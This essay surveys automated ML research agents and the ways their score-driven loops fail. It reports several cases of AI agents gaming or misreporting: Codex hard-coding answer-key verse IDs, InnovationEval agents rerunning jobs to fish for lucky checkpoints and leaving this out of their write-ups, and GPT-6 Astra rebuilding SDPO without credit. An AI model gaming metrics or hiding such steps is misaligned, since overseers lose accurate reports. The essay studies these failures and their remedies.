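| Failure | Embedding system, 60+ trials | Clustering system, 150+ trials |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure faults | 18% of trials | 11 of 30 trials in the worst run |
| Repeating known failures | About 5 incidents | At least 6 incidents |
| Small changes around a dead end | At least 5 trials | At least 5 trials |
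| Ignoring cost | No count | 10 trials |

The worst run of infrastructure faults came when the evaluator could not process a tenfold larger batch of codes within its 600-second limit. Eleven trials in a row failed before a person stepped in. In the embedding system, a fault in the code for sharing work between GPUs sent 70 million pieces of text through only one GPU for more than ten hours.

The clustering agent tried training for 100 epochs at least six times, despite instructions not to try this again because it caused overfitting. Each time it argued that the circumstances had changed. That can be a good argument, as Claude Fable 5's retests in the speedrun showed. Each trial took less than an hour, so six repeats were reasonable if one of them might work. The same habit takes much more time in the embedding system, where the agent ran about five trials of configurations that its record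 already listed as failures.

When the agent got stuck, it kept making small changes. It ran five trials in a row on one architecture, all scoring within 0.008 of each other, and tried four values of a single setting, with nearly identical results.

Ignoring cost is the least clear of the four. The embedding agent proposed a type of graph network that needed far more memory than the existing model, without mentioning this, but the proposal also ended in an infrastructure fault. The clustering agent spent ten trials in a row on an extra loss term that hardly improved genre purity, which could equally count as getting stuck. In both incidents, the agent didn't weigh what it might learn from a trial against the resources the trial would use, but the incidents overlap too much with the other three categories to show how often this happened.

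### When a check is worth its price

The embedding system has a second agent that reads each new program and rewrites faulty parts before the run starts. An earlier version of this agent only described the faults and left the repairs to the first agent. That version returned unreadable output 14 times in a row, and the first agent put the same forbidden file operation back six times. The current version repaired 14 faults on its first use, including one that would have run an eight-GPU job on one GPU.

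The clustering system runs whatever the agent proposes, without such a check, and restores the previous version if the trial fails. In one run, 4 of 21 trials failed.

A simple calculation shows why both choices make sense. Let $p$ be the chance that a trial fails because of an avoidable fault, $q$ the share of such faults that a check catches, $C$ the cost of a trial and $k$ the cost of the check. If a failed trial wastes its full cost, the check pays for itself when

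$$p\,q\,C > k.$$

Chandran and colleagues put the cost of an embedding trial in the hundreds of dollars. Suppose a trial costs $500, and a check costs $1 and catches half the faults. With 18% of trials failing, the check saves an average of $45 per trial. A clustering trial would cost about 66 cents, so even at the worst run's 37% failure rate, the same check would save only 12 cents per trial, less than it costs. It would also slow down a loop in which some trials take six minutes.

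Chandran and colleagues present the rule as an observation from two systems, but it would hold for any loop in which failures use a lot of compute time. Even many failures can use little, though. Li, Liang and Raj (2026), in *MLE Agents*, report 2,798 failed or retried attempts in a search at Meta, more than twice the 1,252 runs that finished. Together these attempts used only about 600 of roughly 5,600 job-hours, so most must have failed early.

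Both Amazon systems also keep records across runs, so that a new run starts with what earlier runs found. An agent may ignore such a record, as the 100-epoch episode shows, but a controlled test suggests that records can help a lot. In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared list of bugs and known fixes on nine data-prediction tasks, with ten seeds per task. In one agent system, the share of attempts that hit a known bug fell from 46% to 7.8%, and all 90 runs produced a valid result, up from 73. The system also stopped hopeless branches automatically, so the list may not account for all of the improvement.

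A bug with a known fix is probably the easiest memory for an agent to use, because an outdated software command fails no matter which model the agent is building, whereas a training length that is bad for one model may suit another.

### "An input representation problem"

During the sixth run of the embedding system, the agent spent five trials combining features that earlier processing had already compressed into 128 numbers. The score had reached 5.48% and was barely moving, which triggered the critic, a separate agent that reads the history only when the best score has risen by less than 8% over five trials. The critic called the gap "an input representation problem" and told the first agent to describe each book by the books that customers bought with it.

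The first agent then built profiles from each book's neighbours and those neighbours' own neighbours. Within three trials, Recall@6 rose to 5.98%, the largest improvement Chandran and colleagues attribute to a single suggestion. The later trials that reached 6.90% built on these profiles.

The rise to 5.98% is a relative gain of 9%, only slightly more than the critic's threshold for progress. It also comes from a single episode, which was not repeated with other random seeds. But the critic named a specific weakness, and the gain came from acting on that advice, so the critic probably deserves much of the credit.

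Chandran and colleagues conclude that an agent works well within one approach but needs outside help to switch to another. People gave that help in the clustering system, but in the embedding system it came from another language model acting as a critic, so a person isn't always necessary. The critic ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and the first agent on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the better idea may have come from the stronger model rather than from having a separate critic.

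A test on another task suggests that a stronger model isn't essential. *AVO* (2026) describes an agent that speeds up small programs for GPUs, with an automatic mechanism that steps in when progress stalls. When the search was repeated without this mechanism, using the same model and the same 24 hours per task, the best program took 34.57 microseconds instead of 18.39 on one task and 484 instead of 327 on the other. Removing the agent's library of background knowledge slowed the best programs much less, by under half a microsecond on the first task and about 47 microseconds on the second.

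An agent may need such a push even when it has noticed that it is stuck. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, the agent repeatedly wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", then proposed another small change to the same design. Earlier in that project, after 29 proposals in a row had brought little progress, people gave the agent access to research papers and explicitly permitted changes to the code. The share of proposals that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, and the best accuracy rose from 95.1% to 96.6%. Because the access and the permission came together, it isn't clear how much each helped.

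### Auto-RecSys and the step to live users

*Auto-RecSys* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta for recommendation models that take days to train. The system tests several ideas in parallel and keeps a file of working procedures and known errors, called a playbook, for each model. The evaluation covers 31 iterations on one model, about half as many as in Amazon's embedding system.

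Li and colleagues report an improvement in how experiments ran, but no gain in recommendation quality. The number of repairs for operational faults, such as choosing the wrong hardware, fell from 4.0 per iteration to 1.3. It jumped when people replaced the baseline model, then fell to an average of 0.5 over the last six iterations, five of which needed no repairs. They did not run a comparison without the playbook, but many of the recorded errors never came back.

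A researcher can approve the ideas and the code or let the system run without approval. Li and colleagues report that, with approval, the hands-on time per idea falls from hours or days to minutes. They prefer to keep the human checks until the playbook is mature, because an unsupervised system may spend days of training on weak ideas.

Auto-RecSys also changed direction without a critic at least once. Six changes that had helped the old baseline failed on the new one. The agent concluded that the new model already captured the same information, and it switched to ideas designed for that model. The agent therefore does not always need outside prompting to change direction, at least when the evidence is this clear.

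Neither Auto-RecSys nor the Amazon study shows a benefit to customers. Amazon had begun live tests but had no results to report. Recall can be a useful guide, since *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) found that Recall@20, multiplied by a second measure, strongly predicted units sold on the shopping site OTTO. That doesn't establish that Recall@6 predicts Amazon book sales.

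Other companies have run live tests of agents' changes. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) reports 1,586 completed trials and nine launches with positive live results in a gaming app owned by NetEase. Engineers chose which candidates to test on users, and the records don't show how many other candidates failed, so the nine launches are weak evidence of the agents' success rate. Zhang and colleagues also warn that their loop could keep a change because of a single lucky run.

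The search at Meta that Li, Liang and Raj describe had a similar weakness. Its agents kept 325 of 1,097 changes, or 29.6%. To be kept, a change had to beat an unchanged model by at least the average difference between identical runs. If scores are normally distributed, a change that does nothing passes that test about 21% of the time. The 325 gains would add up to at least 0.16 on the error measure, but the final model improved by only 0.0224, so many of them must have been luck or overlapped with others. Although the agents could edit code, the two changes that contributed most were adjustments to settings.

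The live test is much better evidence. The final model increased the number of searches by 0.23%, with a margin of error of 0.15 points. Reaching that result took about 360,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $1.1 million at $3 an hour. People had first replaced a score that rewarded the model for predicting obvious clicks. The new score still did not measure speed, and the winning model made the page appear more slowly.

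## A verse-detection task: what happens when the score can be memorised

Amazon's coherence score was misleading because its formula was a poor measure of a catalogue's usefulness. A good formula can also mislead if the agent can see the answers used to calculate the score. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* while building part of an app that checks whether people have memorised the Quran correctly.

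The app uses speech recognition to turn a recitation into text, with plenty of mistakes. A second program then has to work out which verses the person recited and divide the transcript between them, or reject the recording if it isn't a recitation. The data were 258 recordings from users, only four of which were not recitations. The score is a sum of three errors, so lower is better:

$$\text{score} = \text{detection error} + \text{split error} + \text{rejection error}.$$

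The detection error measures how much the verses a program finds differ from the correct ones. The split error is the share of words it places in the wrong verse, and the rejection error is the share of non-recitations it accepts. A program that rejects everything scores 2.

Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.8) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) each made three runs of a loop modelled on Karpathy's. Every run started from the program that rejects everything and lasted at most 30 trials or one hour.

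### Better than the answer key

All six runs arrived at the same general method. The program standardises the spelling, looks up short word sequences to find the right chapter, and aligns the transcript with the chapter's text, allowing for missing and extra words. It then groups the aligned words by verse.

Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 trials, with an average error of 0.0783. Codex made between 16 and 30 trials and averaged 0.0071. It was already ahead after 13 trials, at 0.026 to 0.044, and then worked through the remaining mistakes one at a time. One of its programs contains a rule that maps a single garbled transcript straight to the right verse. The three finished programs contained 39, 19 and 41 verse identifiers, while Claude Code's contained none. (The count is slightly unfair to Codex, because it includes any identifiers that serve a general purpose, such as marking where a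 chapter begins.)

Codex could do this because the evaluator scored the same recordings that the agents were working on and its failure report printed the correct verses after every miss. The instructions did not forbid it. Two recordings had inconsistent labels, so even the answer key scored about 0.008. Two of Codex's programs beat that score.

### A held-out test set and three other changes

For the second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues set aside 107 recordings as a held-out test set and used only the other 151 in the loop. They also removed the correct verses from the failure report, told both agents that there was a test set and that memorising would not help on it, and isolated the runs from one another more strictly.

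| Run | Trials | Score on visible recordings | Held-out detection and split error | Held-out rejections missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, run 1 | 12 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0 of 2 |
| Claude Code, run 2 | 7 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0 of 2 |
| Claude Code, run 3 | 8 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0 of 2 |
| Codex, run 1 | 20 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0 of 2 |
| Codex, run 2 | 8 | 0.045 | 0.088 | 1 of 2 |
| Codex, run 3 | 22 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0 of 2 |

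Codex's new programs contained no verse identifiers. Two of them still scored about 0.008 on the visible recordings, almost as low as in the first study, but did about ten times worse on the held-out ones. Evidently, a program can overfit the visible recordings with rules that look general, so counting identifiers detects only the crudest memorising. The identifiers may also have contributed less to the original score of 0.0071 than they seemed to, though 151 recordings are easier to fit than 258.

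The extra fitting did no visible harm. With rejections excluded, Codex averaged 0.085 on the held-out recordings and Claude Code 0.121, although Askarbekuly and colleagues had expected Codex's solution not to transfer. One Codex program accepted a recording that wasn't a recitation. Because the test set had only two such recordings, that mistake added 0.5 to the program's total and raised Codex's average total to 0.251.

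The same mistake affects the researchers' preregistered prediction that Codex's scores would worsen much more than Claude Code's on held-out data, which they counted as confirmed. The average increase was 0.231 for Codex and 0.052 for Claude Code. Without the missed rejection, Codex's increase is 0.064, hardly different from Claude Code's.

### Three runs per agent

Codex certainly memorised answers in the first study, since anyone can count the identifiers in the published programs. It is less clear how typical this is of Codex. If the choice of agent makes no difference and three of six runs memorise, all three will be Codex runs by chance one time in twenty.

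The evidence that Codex's method transfers better is weaker. Codex beat Claude Code in seven of the nine pairings of their runs, but if the two agents were equally good, Codex would do at least that well 20% of the time. The average difference was 0.036, and a program would lose the same amount by failing completely on two more of the 105 held-out recitations. The missed rejection is even weaker evidence, because it was a single error in twelve decisions and would have been Codex's half the time by chance.

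The four changes were made at the same time, so it is hard to say what stopped the memorising. The held-out set can't have done it alone, because the loop never used it and the agents knew about it only because people told them. The other changes were the warning, the removal of answers from the failure report and the stricter isolation. The paper's conclusion credits the warning, but its discussion more carefully credits all the changes together. Six more runs with no mention of the test set, but otherwise identical, would begin to separate their effects. Two other coding tools, Cursor and Antigravity, also produced no memorised identifiers in six runs of the second set-up, but nobody tried them on the first.

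In ordinary programming, too, agents commonly do better on visible tests than on hidden ones. *SpecBench* (2026) covers 30 tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. Every leading agent passed essentially all the visible tests but fewer of the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models.

### The system it replaced

The app already had a hand-built program for this job, which people had improved over several months. It scored 0.760 on the held-out recordings. The best agent-built program scored 0.079 and has since replaced it. Askarbekuly and colleagues describe this as roughly a tenfold improvement, but 0.5 of the 0.760 comes from one missed rejection. On detection and splitting, the scores are 0.26 and 0.079, a bit more than a threefold improvement.

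That is still a large gain for an hour's unattended work. The old program had an advantage, because people had tuned it on 20 of the same recordings. But they had built it alongside other work and never optimised it for this score, so the comparison is weak evidence of what an expert could do in the same hour. The researchers also used the test set to pick the winner, which slightly inflates the winner's score.

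Some early runs were not properly isolated from each other, and the researchers discarded and repeated those that belonged to the second study. They draw five rules from the whole experience:

- Score the final program on data that the loop never touches.
- Keep correct answers out of the feedback.
- Start every run in a clean environment.
- Check that the agent's own tools carry nothing over from one run to the next.
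- Report the parts of a score separately, and write down predictions beforehand.

The agents also improved the data. Both flagged the same recording as wrongly labelled, and people later confirmed the error.

### How scores give answers away

Hiding the answers doesn't fully solve the problem, because every score reveals a little about them. Blum and Hardt (2015) show this in *The Ladder* for competitions in which entrants submit predictions and see only a score. If the score depends on 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels, an entrant can submit 500 sets of random guesses, keep those that score above 50%, and take a majority vote among them for each label. Each set kept agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The result would score about 58% on those 4,000 labels and 50% on any others, even though the entrant never looked at the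 data.

A keep-or-discard loop can leak information in the same way, usually unintentionally. Whether the loop keeps a change depends partly on the particular validation examples, and the agent's next proposal depends on what the loop kept. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) measures this by counting the possible histories. If the agent learns only whether each of 50 changes set a new best, there are $\binom{49}{6}$, or about 14 million, ways to reach the seventh new best. Each could have led the agent to a different program, so in the worst case the loop has chosen from 14 million programs rather than 50.

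With $N$ possible programs and $n$ validation examples, the measured and true error rates of all of them differ by no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 5,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 2.8 percentage points for 50 programs chosen in advance and 4.5 for the 14 million. If the agent sees each exact score, as in Karpathy's loop, every trial could return any of 5,001 values, and the margin grows to more than 20 points. This is a worst-case guarantee, not a forecast, but it shows how much less an agent can learn about the validation set from a yes or no than from a number.

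### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, restricts what a loop reports. When a new program arrives, the Ladder measures its error on the hidden data and compares it with $R_{t-1}$, the best error reported so far. If the new error is lower by more than a minimum improvement $\eta$, such as 0.01, the Ladder reports it, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats $R_{t-1}$, so the entrant learns only that there was no clear improvement. With $\eta = 0.01$, a reported error that starts at 0.30 can fall at most 30 times, however many programs someone submits.

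With ordinary scoring, the possible distortion grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 to 10,000 multiplies it by ten. The same increase raises the Ladder's guaranteed limit by only about 11% on a 4,000-example test set. The right $\eta$ is hard to know in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that requires an improvement of one standard error, computed from the differences between the two programs on each example.

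They point out that anyone who uses a test set only to check for clear improvements is more or less following the Ladder. Karpathy's loop is similar, but it accepts any improvement, however small, and shows the agent the scores of failed trials.

Withholding those scores may do little harm to the agents' results. In Bertran and colleagues' experiments on eight tasks, agents that learned only whether they had set a new best did as well as agents that saw every score, or slightly better. The loop can still report crashes, running times and file sizes, which don't depend on the validation answers.

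The Ladder keeps the best score accurate but doesn't guarantee that every accepted change is a real improvement. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, propose a stricter method called REUSE, which returns only the decision and requires stronger evidence as the number of possible histories grows. They tested it in 30 searches of 200 rounds, with up to eight proposals per round and 2,000 validation examples. A loop that kept the best proposal whenever it improved the score accepted about 390 changes, 75 of which did not help on fresh data. REUSE accepted about 96, all of which helped. Both loops improved the final model's accuracy by 7.0 percentage points, so, as in Hu and Tang's experiments, the stricter rule made the record of accepted changes more trustworthy but did not produce a better model.

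### ImageNet and Kaggle

By the late 2010s, researchers had been choosing image models on the same two test sets for almost a decade, which should have made overfitting likely. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original procedures to collect new test images for CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet. Accuracy on the new images was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

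Reuse is an unlikely explanation for the drop. Newer models generally lost less accuracy than older ones, though reuse should have hurt them most because they had had more chances to adapt to the old images. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test came with about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. The ranking of the models also hardly changed. NASNet-A even rose from fourth to first on ImageNet, though its search had used CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. When they picked easier ones, the ImageNet accuracies almost returned to their old levels.

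Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, allows a cleaner test because it usually splits each test set at random. Entrants see their scores on one part during the contest, and the other part decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, some with tens of thousands of submissions. Overfitting was usually absent or below one percentage point. Of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had clearly larger gaps. Four of those had very small test sets, and the fifth had a test set that wasn't split at random.

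The effect may be small partly because competing models make mostly the same mistakes, as *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) proposes. If two models are each 90% accurate and make independent errors, the chance difference between their scores on 10,000 examples has a standard deviation of 0.42 percentage points. If they are both right or both wrong on 98% of the examples, the standard deviation falls to 0.14 points, so choosing the higher-scoring model selects much less for luck.

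Roelofs and colleagues suggest a test set of at least 10,000 examples, but the verse task had only 258. In Kim and Park's *MAGNET* (2026), an automated loop tried about 5,000 configurations of a video-safety classifier on the same 592 videos. It tried more than 3,300 of them between the fifth and ninth versions, and the classifier ended up with four fewer false negatives and three more false alarms. That change could easily disappear on new videos, and Kim and Park recommend a separate test set.

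Classical search has the same weakness. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed large collections of hyperparameter searches, leaving out those with almost nothing to gain. In about 60% of the searches, the final choice did at least as well on test data as every configuration that had led earlier in the search. In about 10%, it did worse than the default or the first configuration tried.

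### Agents that can read the data

Kaggle's entrants could not see the test labels, so the reassuring results apply only to agents that can't see them either. The results seem to hold for those agents. Bertran and colleagues gave Claude agents only scores, and validation results stayed close to held-out results on all eight tasks, over up to several hundred trials.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with agents working on old Kaggle competitions. When agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, they beat about 57% of human entrants after 24 hours and no more after 72 hours. With fixed data, hidden labels and an outside evaluator, they beat 72% after 24 hours and 76% after 72 hours. Choosing the final program on fresh data instead of the reused set made little difference, so the earlier lack of improvement probably came from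 noisy and faulty scoring rather than overfitting. The researchers warn that agents with more computing power may still overfit.

In a stress test, Bertran and colleagues also gave agents the validation data, including the answers, and told them to maximise the validation score "at all costs". In 38 of 102 saved versions, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples. The test doesn't isolate the effect of access, because the prompt changed too and some tasks had smaller validation sets or deliberately wrong labels. Codex, however, memorised verses without such a prompt.

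Bertran and colleagues used the same experiment to test a way of detecting the problem. One agent summarises the winning method in at most 128 tokens, and a fresh agent rebuilds it from only the summary and the training data. The summary has room for a good recipe but not for thousands of memorised answers. The rebuilt model fell short for all 38 overfitted versions and for only 6 of the other 64.

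A held-out test set still protects against this, provided the agent can't reach it. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) froze the selected changes after the search and then scored them once. For an economic forecasting task, *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) went further and assembled the test data, covering 2017 to 2025, only after the search had ended. The data were therefore not in the agent's working folder during the search, but an agent with internet access could have downloaded the same figures, and a language model may have memorised some of them in training.

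## Can agents choose the search space as well?

In every loop described so far, people set the goal and the score. One argument is that such loops can never replace open-ended research, in which someone also has to find the question, the method and the measure of success. It has three premises: a search can find only what is in its search space, a fixed score can't show that another score would be better, and short, low-compute trials rule out ideas that help only at scale or after several steps that lower the score.

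### What is true by definition

A search can't return anything outside its space, however capable the agent is. Autoresearch couldn't have found the training text that gave nanochat its biggest speed-up, because Karpathy had fixed the data. But we can't tell from this how much a given space leaves out.

The claim about scores has a short proof. Suppose a loop minimises $f$, but people want a low value of a different measure, $g$. Take two situations in which every program has the same $f$ but a different $g$. A search that reads only $f$ makes the same choices in both, so it cannot distinguish them. This applies to TPE and CMA-ES, but not to a language model that can also read the data, the code and the outputs. In the verse-detection study, both agents found a wrong label, and Amazon's embedding agent fixed a gap in coverage that its score did not measure. Amazon's clustering agent, however,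 kept raising coherence while the groups became useless.

The premise about short trials is part arithmetic and part guess. The arithmetic is that a keep-or-discard loop rejects whatever scores worse today. In an invented example, two training methods have errors that fall with the budget $B$, measured in five-minute trials:

$$E_{\text{old}} = 3.00\,B^{-0.05}, \qquad E_{\text{new}} = 3.20\,B^{-0.06}.$$

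After one trial's worth of training, the new method is 6.7% worse, so the loop discards it. The new method becomes better once $B^{0.01}$ exceeds 3.20/3.00, which takes about 635 times the budget of one trial, or 53 hours of training.

Changes that hurt on their own but help in combination cause a similar problem. If an agent has 50 possible changes and only one particular set of three helps, there are 19,600 sets to choose from, and trying them all would take 196 nights at 100 trials a night. The agent needs some reason to try the right set early. This is difficult but possible, since Claude Fable 5 found pairs of changes in the speedrun that helped together even though each hurt on its own.

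Many good ideas may show their benefit only in longer runs, as Chavarro Polania's eight-layer network did when it overtook the six-layer one. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers it possible that much algorithmic progress depends on methods that work only at new scales. If so, progress would slow whenever the largest training runs stopped growing. A person limited to five minutes per trial would discard these ideas too. People avoid this by doing a few long runs, or by training at several sizes and extrapolating, and an agent that controls its own budget could do the same.

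### Arbitrary programs, and the ones an agent would write

The best reply to the argument is that a space of arbitrary programs excludes very little, and that people can let an agent set the space, the score and the budget as well. I think this reply shows that "never" is too strong.

As long as people fix the question and the score, the work is by definition not open-ended, whoever does it. This doesn't show whether an agent would choose the question and the score well, which has to be tested by experiment.

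The reply leaves out the difference between the programs a space allows and the programs an agent would write. If the proposals are independent, the formula for random search still applies, but the share of the space that the target fills is replaced by the chance that the agent proposes a useful idea. For a familiar change, such as a smaller batch, that chance may be high enough for a few trials to find it. If the agent would propose an idea only once in 10,000 proposals, 300 trials have about a 3% chance of finding it. METR's agents were free to build something like Brunborg's n-gram table in the speedrun, but didn't.

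An agent that sets its own score also needs some basis for choosing it. If it picks whichever score it can raise fastest, it will pick an easy one. Adding a higher-level score to judge the others doesn't solve this, because someone has to choose that one too. Human researchers have no final score either, and rely on a trained sense of what matters and on how other people use their results. An agent could learn from the same sources, so the lack of a final score doesn't in principle prevent it from choosing well.

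### InnovationEval: one discovery to match

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that set the problem and the scoring but left the method to the agent. InnovationEval, from the research institute Epoch AI, gives an agent a strong existing program for post-training, the stage that teaches a model to solve problems after it has learned to predict text. The agent has to invent a technique that beats that program. Its result is compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique, invented by people, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

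Epoch AI chose Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol because neither had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth about $9,000 at $3 an hour, and no internet access.

Fable 5 found no real improvement. By a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. The part of the method that the task allowed achieved 15% of the gain at similar training times, and even that part seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to.

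This is one of the few cases that show whether the search or the search space limited the agents' gain. SDPO was a program the agents could have written, so the space contained a method with the full gain. The missing 85% was therefore due to the agents' search.

Both agents also reran nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results. Karpathy's loop selects lucky runs by accident, but these agents recognised in their notes that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both agents described their mechanisms at length, even though the mechanisms did little, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

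Knowing about SDPO was not enough for the agents to match its result. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score in the experiment by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short, even though Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

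Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas, not just having them, remains a bottleneck. This makes the main result harder to interpret, because an agent that thought of something as good as SDPO but failed to make it work would get the same score as an agent with no ideas.

The human side of the comparison is also selective, because SDPO worked well enough to publish and many human attempts don't. A fairer test would give several human teams the same program and 3,000 GPU-hours each. Owen and Bye's "not yet" is based on one problem and a handful of models, and they expect it to become outdated quickly because recent models do far better than those of a year earlier.

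### The same compute, spent on known methods

Another post-training experiment used almost the same amount of compute and went much better. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents eight GPUs each for 104 hours, or about 3,300 GPU-hours. The agents started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model trained only to predict text, and could see one another's results. They could not use a stronger model as a teacher. The scores below are averages over tests of six abilities, and the agents didn't know that the held-out tests existed.

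| Model | Development tests | Held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| The agents' best model | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| The vendor's own post-trained model | 66.5 | 47.9 |

The last two rows are best read as a tie, since the vendor's model scored slightly higher, 66.4 to 66.1, under the settings the agents had worked with. Matching it for about $12,000 is still impressive. The ban on teacher models was only partial, because much of the public training data came from stronger models.

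The agents matched a vendor's recipe by recombining known methods. They trained on public examples of step-by-step reasoning, added reinforcement learning with a small change that one agent had introduced, merged the parameters of one another's models, and trained the merged model on its own best answers. In InnovationEval, known methods were not enough to match a new invention. The two experiments used different models, so the type of task may not explain the whole difference.

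All four agents settled on the same collection of reasoning examples within the first hour. They tried alternatives later, got lower scores and dropped them. By then the agents had tuned the recipe around the first collection, which put the alternatives at a disadvantage, though the first collection may still have been the best. The same handicap led Prime Intellect's agents to reject a good optimiser in May. Zhou and colleagues say the clearest limit they observed was how few different ideas the agents had. The agents also checked the format and difficulty of their data but rarely checked whether its answers were correct.

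Zhou and colleagues deliberately left the research procedure open. Earlier versions of their system required a form for each recipe and an approval for each experiment, and in their experience this held strong agents back more than it helped, though they offer no controlled comparison. An operator still set the goal, the tests and the length of the campaign. That operator may be an agent, so the design already lets an agent set the terms of the search, but only on a person's behalf.

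### Choosing the next experiment

Setting a research agenda involves many smaller choices, and agents may already make some of them as well as experts. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The benchmark tests the last two skills on eight fixed problems from AI research. The model being tested decides what to run, and a separate coding agent, which is the same for every model, runs it. This avoids a problem in InnovationEval, where difficulty with execution made the results harder to interpret.

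The measure is a compute multiplier,

$$m = \frac{\text{experimental compute the expert needed}}{\text{experimental compute the model needed}},$$

for reaching the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. If an expert needed the full 40 GPU-hours allowed, Opus would need about 17. Sherburn recruited 24 experts, about three per problem, and used the best attempt on each as the baseline.

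Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. The models' final scores show no such acceleration, possibly because of diminishing returns. If each doubling of compute adds two points to the score, a model that scores only two points higher than another at every budget has twice its multiplier. The multiplier can therefore rise quickly while final scores improve slowly.

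Opus 5.5 is probably already better than most experts at deciding which experiment to run next once someone has posed the problem. TasteVal leaves out the choice of problem, which is the part of Sherburn's definition closest to open-ended research.

### ScientistTwo: 86 of 107 problems

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results so far from a system that covers most of a research project. The system, developed mainly at Google, takes a published method and lists its limitations. It proposes ideas to overcome them, ranks these by novelty, and tests the top ones on part of the data before running the full set of benchmarks. It then removes components one at a time to see which matter, writes a paper, and runs further experiments in response to an AI reviewer.

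The system improved on the published result in 86 of 107 problems. The average improvement was 25.2%, but the median was 7.7%, so a few large gains raise the average a lot. The pipeline picks the idea with the best results on the full benchmarks, so some of the smaller gains may be due to luck.

People chose the problems, each from a paper accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Someone had therefore already found a question on which progress was possible, worked out how to measure that progress and written code that ran. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that the tasks come with data sets and executable metrics, which its own experiments with agents lacked. Nam and colleagues say openly that a person defines the challenge and the AI finds the way. The 86 successes therefore measure how well the system writes follow-up papers. Much human research also consists of follow-up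 papers, but these depend on someone having written the original paper.

Within those limits, ScientistTwo has more freedom than the agent in Karpathy's loop. It decides what is wrong with a method and which extra measurements would answer a critic. Its new ideas did not always produce larger gains than small configuration edits. On four problems from one conference, AutoSOTA, which improves published code and whose logs Ji and Ding used, gained 7.2% on average through such edits, while ScientistTwo gained 3.8%. On 33 problems from another conference, ScientistTwo gained 13.9% and AutoSOTA gained 8.5%.

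*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* estimates that each problem costs about $3,800 and takes two to three days, based on 33 of the 107 problems. At that rate, all 107 would cost about $400,000.

### A reviewer as the score

Judging a whole paper needs a broader measure than bits per byte, so Nam and colleagues used two AI reviewers. The system revises each paper to raise its rating from one of them, ScholarPeer. They did not use the other, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, during development. The table gives ratings out of ten for the 49 papers on which they tested the effect of revision.

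| Rounds of revision | ScholarPeer, rating | ScholarPeer, accepted | Stanford reviewer, rating | Stanford reviewer, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 23 | 5.6 | 24 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 39 | 5.8 | 36 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 46 | 5.7 | 34 |

The first round improved results with both reviewers. The second gained seven acceptances from ScholarPeer but lost two from the Stanford reviewer, probably because the system had begun to overfit to ScholarPeer, the reviewer it could consult. The verse-detection programs likewise overfitted to their visible recordings. Agents that write their own measures of success will have the same problem whenever the measure is another model's assessment.

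Nam and colleagues compare ScientistTwo's papers favourably with accepted human papers from two of the three conferences, but they count only the 86 problems on which the system succeeded. The Stanford reviewer accepted 94 of the 107 original papers. It accepted 62 of ScientistTwo's papers, and the system had nothing to submit on the other 21 problems. The originals set a high standard, since 64 of them were conference highlights. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't reach that level yet.

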